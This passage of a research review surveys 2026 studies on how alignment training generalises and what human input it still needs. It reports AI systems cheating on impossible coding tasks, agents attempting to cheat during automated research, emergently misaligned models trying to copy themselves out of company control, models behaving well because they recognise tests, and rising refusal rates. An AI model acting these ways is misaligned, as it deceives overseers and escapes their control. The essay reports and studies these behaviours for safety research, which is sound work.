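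OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a mostly negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing good actions, and another copy on the same number of documents about AIs choosing bad ones. A third copy got neither set. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

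On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were small. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on no documents. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the copy that had read about bad AIs did better than the one that had read about good AIs. Averaged over the agent tests, the three copies did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make AI misbehaviour more prominent to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later.

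OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's findings. OpenAI used fictional scenarios written by other researchers, not explanations of a spec, and followed them with training unrelated to safety. In Anthropic's experiments, the later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, and in Li and colleagues' experiments, the examples followed the same spec as the documents.

Baines and colleagues also found that the effect of charter documents depends on the training that follows. In a Gemma 4 model, the documents raised charter-following by 34% when followed by supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% when followed by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When reinforcement learning included written reasoning, the model often considered the charter's requirements, sometimes quoting them, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Across these studies, documents help most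 when later examples or rewards support the same behaviour.

### Rewarding good traits directly

OpenAI had more success with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, published in June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible risks. A language model generated conversations that tested each trait in areas such as health, law and engineering, with grading criteria for each conversation. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, before an important visit. A good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances and sets clear conditions for stopping.

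These conversations made up 5% of one model's training data. A comparison model had the same starting point and the same amount of computation, but trained only on OpenAI's standard data. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests built separately by others, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Its gains were statistically significant on 30 tests, and its losses were significant on three.

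The researchers then restricted the new data to conversations about health. The resulting model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. In one test, which used coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, the share of cases in which the model avoided cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The training and test subjects had almost nothing in common on the surface, but they often called for similar behaviour. For example, admitting that a medical study can't be verified and admitting that a program doesn't work both require honesty.

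The most useful control used the same conversations with different rewards. The model improved significantly on seven of ten tests when graders rewarded the chosen traits, but on none when they rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. As with Anthropic's advice data, difficult questions were not enough without a high standard for the answers.

Part of the gain may have come from the trained model refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, while the comparison model refused 13.2%, and refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

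A model might also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Sixteen of the 53 tests used material from real users, which makes them harder to recognise as tests. The trained model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to what users would notice.

The trained model was also harder to corrupt. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered its score on a general test of misalignment by 8 points, compared with 36 points for a model that had no reinforcement learning of any kind. Because of that comparison, the result doesn't show that the traits in particular made the model more resistant.

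### The same effect in the harmful direction

Jagadeesh and colleagues compare their health result to an earlier finding that training a model on bad health information makes it misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the first well-known case, from 2025, models trained to write insecure code gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a base model can imitate many characters, and narrow training makes one of them more likely to appear. Training on careless medical advice would then favour a character who is careless or malicious in general, while training on honest medical advice would favour one who is also honest about code.

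O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, show that harmful behaviour can also spread far beyond the topics in the training data. They fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 18,447 conversations containing risky advice about money, medicine and extreme sports. The model's rate of misbehaviour then averaged 41% across six tests that went well beyond such advice, including questions about its goals and a chance to copy itself out of the company's control.

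The researchers tried to contain the damage with documents describing a special mode, identified by an invented word, in which an AI may misbehave for research purposes. They then presented the risky advice as taking place in that mode. Outside it, the misbehaviour rate on the six tests was 17%. A simpler method was to tell the model during training that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice, then leave that instruction out afterwards. This worked about as well on these tests and better on risky advice itself. The documents did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, so a method that works at one model size may not work at another.

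Developers would like to know in advance what else a dataset will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested this with 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They trained models on one value at a time, using either 4,000 preference pairs or 5,000 synthetic examples, and measured the effect on the others. If a model acts on a value in a share a of test cases before training and a′ after it, the effect is

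(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, or (a′ − a) / a if it falls

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's internal activity when it acted on each value worked better, with a correlation of 0.45, but still left most of the variation unexplained. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues also cite evidence that training a model to be more empathetic can make it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a harmless-sounding principle will be harmless, and the only sure way to learn its effects is to test the trained model widely.

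### How new were the situations?

The studies mean different things by a new situation, and some of their tests leave little room to measure further improvement.

| Study | Who ran it | What the training examples left out | Room for improvement on the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, advice data | Anthropic | Tools, and dilemmas facing the AI itself | Almost none, with misbehaviour at about 1% |
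| Li and colleagues, agent tests | Anthropic fellows and staff | Tools and long tasks | Little, with misbehaviour near zero when fine-tuning data were plentiful |
| Baines and colleagues, trading world | Arcadia Impact and Resolution | Conflicts between the two rules, or two of the seven clauses | A great deal |
| OpenAI, midtraining | OpenAI | Realistic chats and agent tasks | Less on multiple-choice questions, where every version scored well |
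| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health data only | OpenAI | Every subject except health | Varied, with the comparison model scoring from 14% to 94% on the tests described in detail |

The health experiment is the strongest evidence that good behaviour can spread to new subjects, because it kept the most out of training and many of its tests were far from saturated. But OpenAI designed the training, ran the comparison and built many of the tests. Outsiders can't repeat that experiment or Anthropic's on the same models, because neither company releases them. The agent result from model spec midtraining has the best independent support, although its tests differed less from the training situations.

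Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the company's agent scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't rule out harmful action in untested situations. They also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

### What replaces the comparisons

None of the successful interventions needed a large new set of human comparisons. Language models wrote the advice, the documents and the trait conversations. But each project started from a written account of good behaviour (a constitution, a spec or a list of traits), and people had to decide which failures mattered enough to address. The rewriting step in *Teaching Claude Why* worked only because Claude Sonnet 4 could apply the constitution to a difficult case better in its second draft than in its first.

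Claude Sonnet 4 had already been trained with RLHF, so its second drafts drew on human feedback that isn't included in the 3 million tokens. A developer with only a base model might get much worse advice from the same six steps. None of these studies compared generators trained on different amounts of human feedback, so they don't show how much the method needs.

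## What do people still have to supply?

When models make the comparisons, people still have to decide how an assistant should behave and check whether it behaves that way. Anthropic credits 60 people with helping write its current constitution, and OpenAI has surveyed about 1,000 members of the public about how its models should behave. Doctors have written medical grading criteria that researchers can reuse thousands of times. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, but the agents relied on tests that people had chosen or built.

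### Who writes the rules

Anthropic published Claude's current constitution in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on Claude's behaviour, so all other training should be consistent with it. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the document. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and safety, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material about Claude's nature. Anthropic names 60 people in the acknowledgements, 17 of them from outside the company, including a bishop and a priest. Claude models also commented on drafts and often wrote first-draft text for the human authors, so the human feedback used to train those models probably influenced the document too.

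A constitution's author makes choices that have much wider effects than a labeller's. In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, speaking for himself, said that constitutions matter more for creating and grading training data than as direct instructions to a model. A badly worded paragraph can affect every example that a model writes or grades with it, rather than just the one pair of responses affected by a labeller's mistake.

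OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has more authors. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says that dozens of people have written text for it and that anyone at the company can propose changes. Staff from many departments approve the final version.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ on how much people should spell out. Carlsmith argues that models already understand moral common sense, and that strict rules can make them behave worse because rules rarely capture everything people know about a situation. Anthropic therefore explains its reasons and leaves most decisions to Claude's judgment, apart from a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI wants rules specific enough for people to debate and test. It has found that some guidance becomes unnecessary as models improve. For example, the Spec advised earlier models to show their working on difficult calculations, but newer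 models learn to do this through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence won't determine which trade-offs a model should make when people disagree about values. Even if a model could predict exactly what every group wanted, someone would still have to decide whose wishes it should follow. The experiment with poems about the sun was a simpler case, in which a model could not discover a preference that nobody had stated.

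### Asking the public

Developers can let the public choose some of the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained a model on a constitution based on public input. Four of the researchers turned that input into the constitution, so a small group still influenced the result. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that model's performance as equivalent or even superior, but notes that the process is a kind of majority rule.

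OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, mostly about matters of opinion, and explained their choices. They did not have to read the Model Spec. The survey produced between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings, fewer than OpenAI had used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the larger disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on "data related to human preferences", and some of the agreement may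 have come from that training instead of the Spec.

The team tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if the survey grows much larger.

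OpenAI treated the public's input as advice, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It had a reasonable case for not simply following the rankings, since a person judging one political message might not consider what would happen if a model wrote millions of them. However, OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes how the company has also sought advice in discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Conversations like these can bring out arguments that a survey would miss, but they don't show how many people accept them.

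### Doctors' judgments, used thousands of times

General principles don't cover which symptoms call for an ambulance, so someone with medical knowledge has to write the rubric for grading answers about symptoms. A model can then apply that rubric to any number of answers.

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, shows how far criteria and grades can be reused. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used its criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The study applied criteria 41,180 times, typically about 12 per summary. Most of these uses involved criteria specific to one conversation, but HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations, accounted for 6,152 of them, an average of about 180 each. The study also checked its own grader against 6,200 of the grades that doctors had given to other models' answers.

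The criteria didn't fit the new task perfectly. Some HealthBench conversations had several turns, so the researchers had to join the user's messages into a single search query. They also repeated the analysis without criteria about seeking medical care, which left 247 summaries with no criteria for accuracy or completeness. Advice to see a doctor may matter more in a conversation about symptoms than in a search summary, and someone has to make that judgment whenever criteria are reused for a new task.

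Doctors also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave using the 34 consensus criteria. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They passed 77% of answers. Two people passing answers at random at that rate would disagree 35% of the time. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on criteria about seeking more context. An assistant trained on one doctor's grades would learn some judgments that a second doctor would reject.

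### Why disagreement raises the amount of data needed

A developer can measure an average preference with surprisingly few people. If opinion is evenly split and n randomly chosen people answer the same question, the 95% margin of error is about

1 / √n

With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, whether the population is a town or a continent. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which left an average of about 37 in each of the other 18 countries. With 37 people, the margin is about 16 points. Reaching 3 points in every country would take about 19,000 participants if they all answered the same question, and more if each saw only a few of the prompts, as OpenAI's participants did.

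Differences between groups are harder still to measure. If a developer splits a sample into two equal groups, each group's average has twice the variance of the overall average because it comes from half as many people. Subtracting one average from the other doubles the variance again, so the developer needs four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the overall average.

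The feedback a developer needs depends on whether the assistant should suit the majority or every group of users. Suppose 80% of one group prefers blunt answers, 80% of another prefers gentle ones, and the first group makes up 90% of both users and raters. Blunt answers then win 74% of the pooled comparisons, and a reward model trained without information about who made each comparison will favour them for everyone. Those comparisons are enough to choose a default for the majority. An assistant that suits both groups needs labels that record each rater's group, and enough labels from the smaller group.

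Models can predict some of the missing preferences, as Mahbub and colleagues showed with national opinions, but not for every group. OpenAI has invested in letting users customise its models, which is another way to collect individual preferences without surveying every group in advance.

### What people prefer and what they would say

A person's comparisons show which answer they want from an assistant, which may not be the answer they would give themselves. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the "Turing-test gap".

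In the formula behind DPO, preference training ideally multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting probabilities. Suppose people answer a question briefly 80% of the time and thoroughly 20% of the time, but the thorough answer has a reward one point higher, so readers choose it in 73% of comparisons. A model that starts with the human mix will give the thorough answer about 40% of the time if β is 1, and more than 99.9% of the time if β is 0.1. Readers may be happier with the trained model, but it's a poor guide to how people would answer.

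Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models using only answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. They weighted every answer equally in some training runs and gave popular answers more weight in others. The stronger this weighting, the lower the probability a model gave to new human answers. The same thing happened when they favoured unpopular answers or assigned the weights at random. The drop in probability therefore comes from weighting answers unequally, not from people's preferences in particular. In a separate test, DPO also made models worse at matching what people write, though better at matching their preferences.

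It is often harmless for an assistant to answer differently from people, since a person who writes careless answers may still want careful ones. The difference matters when researchers use a model in place of survey participants, or when a company uses one to guess what the public thinks. Telling the model to adopt a persona recovered some of the average human style but less of the variety in people's answers. Training on human answers worked better. A developer who needs a model of what people say therefore can't replace human answers with comparisons, however many it collects.

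### What companies pay people to do

According to Lambert, many new teams avoid collecting preference data from scratch by using AI feedback or existing reward models. Teams that do buy human data now also pay people to write prompts, which determine the subjects a model trains on, and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Buyers may have to book work in mathematics or coding weeks in advance.

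These are one practitioner's observations, not a company's accounts, so they don't show whether total spending is rising or falling. But they suggest that the number of comparisons is becoming a less useful measure of human effort, because a few hundred difficult problems from specialists could cost more than thousands of quick choices between two chatbot answers.

### Handing over the research

People also have to notice failures, think of ways to fix them and test the results. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that did much of this work. The project, part of Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations.

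For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. They then saw the model's scores and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. They could not see the test questions or train on answers from a stronger model. On each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closed. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks, which discourages methods that improve one score and neglect the rest. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is only 30%. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests.

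The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A check on three standard tests excluded methods that clearly reduced general ability.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

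Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results either. So for failures that already have good benchmarks, people may contribute more by building the benchmarks than by suggesting training methods.

Anthropic also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of just over 2,000 examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this about 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the normal procedure uses about 30 million, though the figure doesn't show how many of them involve human judgment.

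The 2,000 examples don't fully replace that procedure, because the released model also had to behave well in ways the benchmarks don't measure. The examples came from simple templates and public datasets, and the datasets may contain earlier human work. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is serious because a few conflicting examples reversed the trading clerk's behaviour in Baines and colleagues' experiments.

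### Who checks the result?

Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the checking in this project. It reviewed about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this review caught most of the cheating, because the agents' intentions still tend to appear in their written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models. The agents in the main experiments also used Opus 4.8, so it could have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

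In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage the work. In much of alignment research, people can't easily tell a good result from a bad one. Chen and colleagues consider their own project safer because benchmarks determine whether a fix works. That helps, but some of those benchmarks use a language model to grade the answers, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tests are only proxies for how models behave in real use. Some failures are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

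Finding a rare failure takes many human checks. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, reviewers have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, or $75,000 at the rate Anthropic paid its human researchers. An AI judge could flag suspicious conversations first, but people would still have to sample the ones it didn't flag. They would also have to repeat the check after any training that might change the model's behaviour. The check only works if reviewers can recognise the failure.
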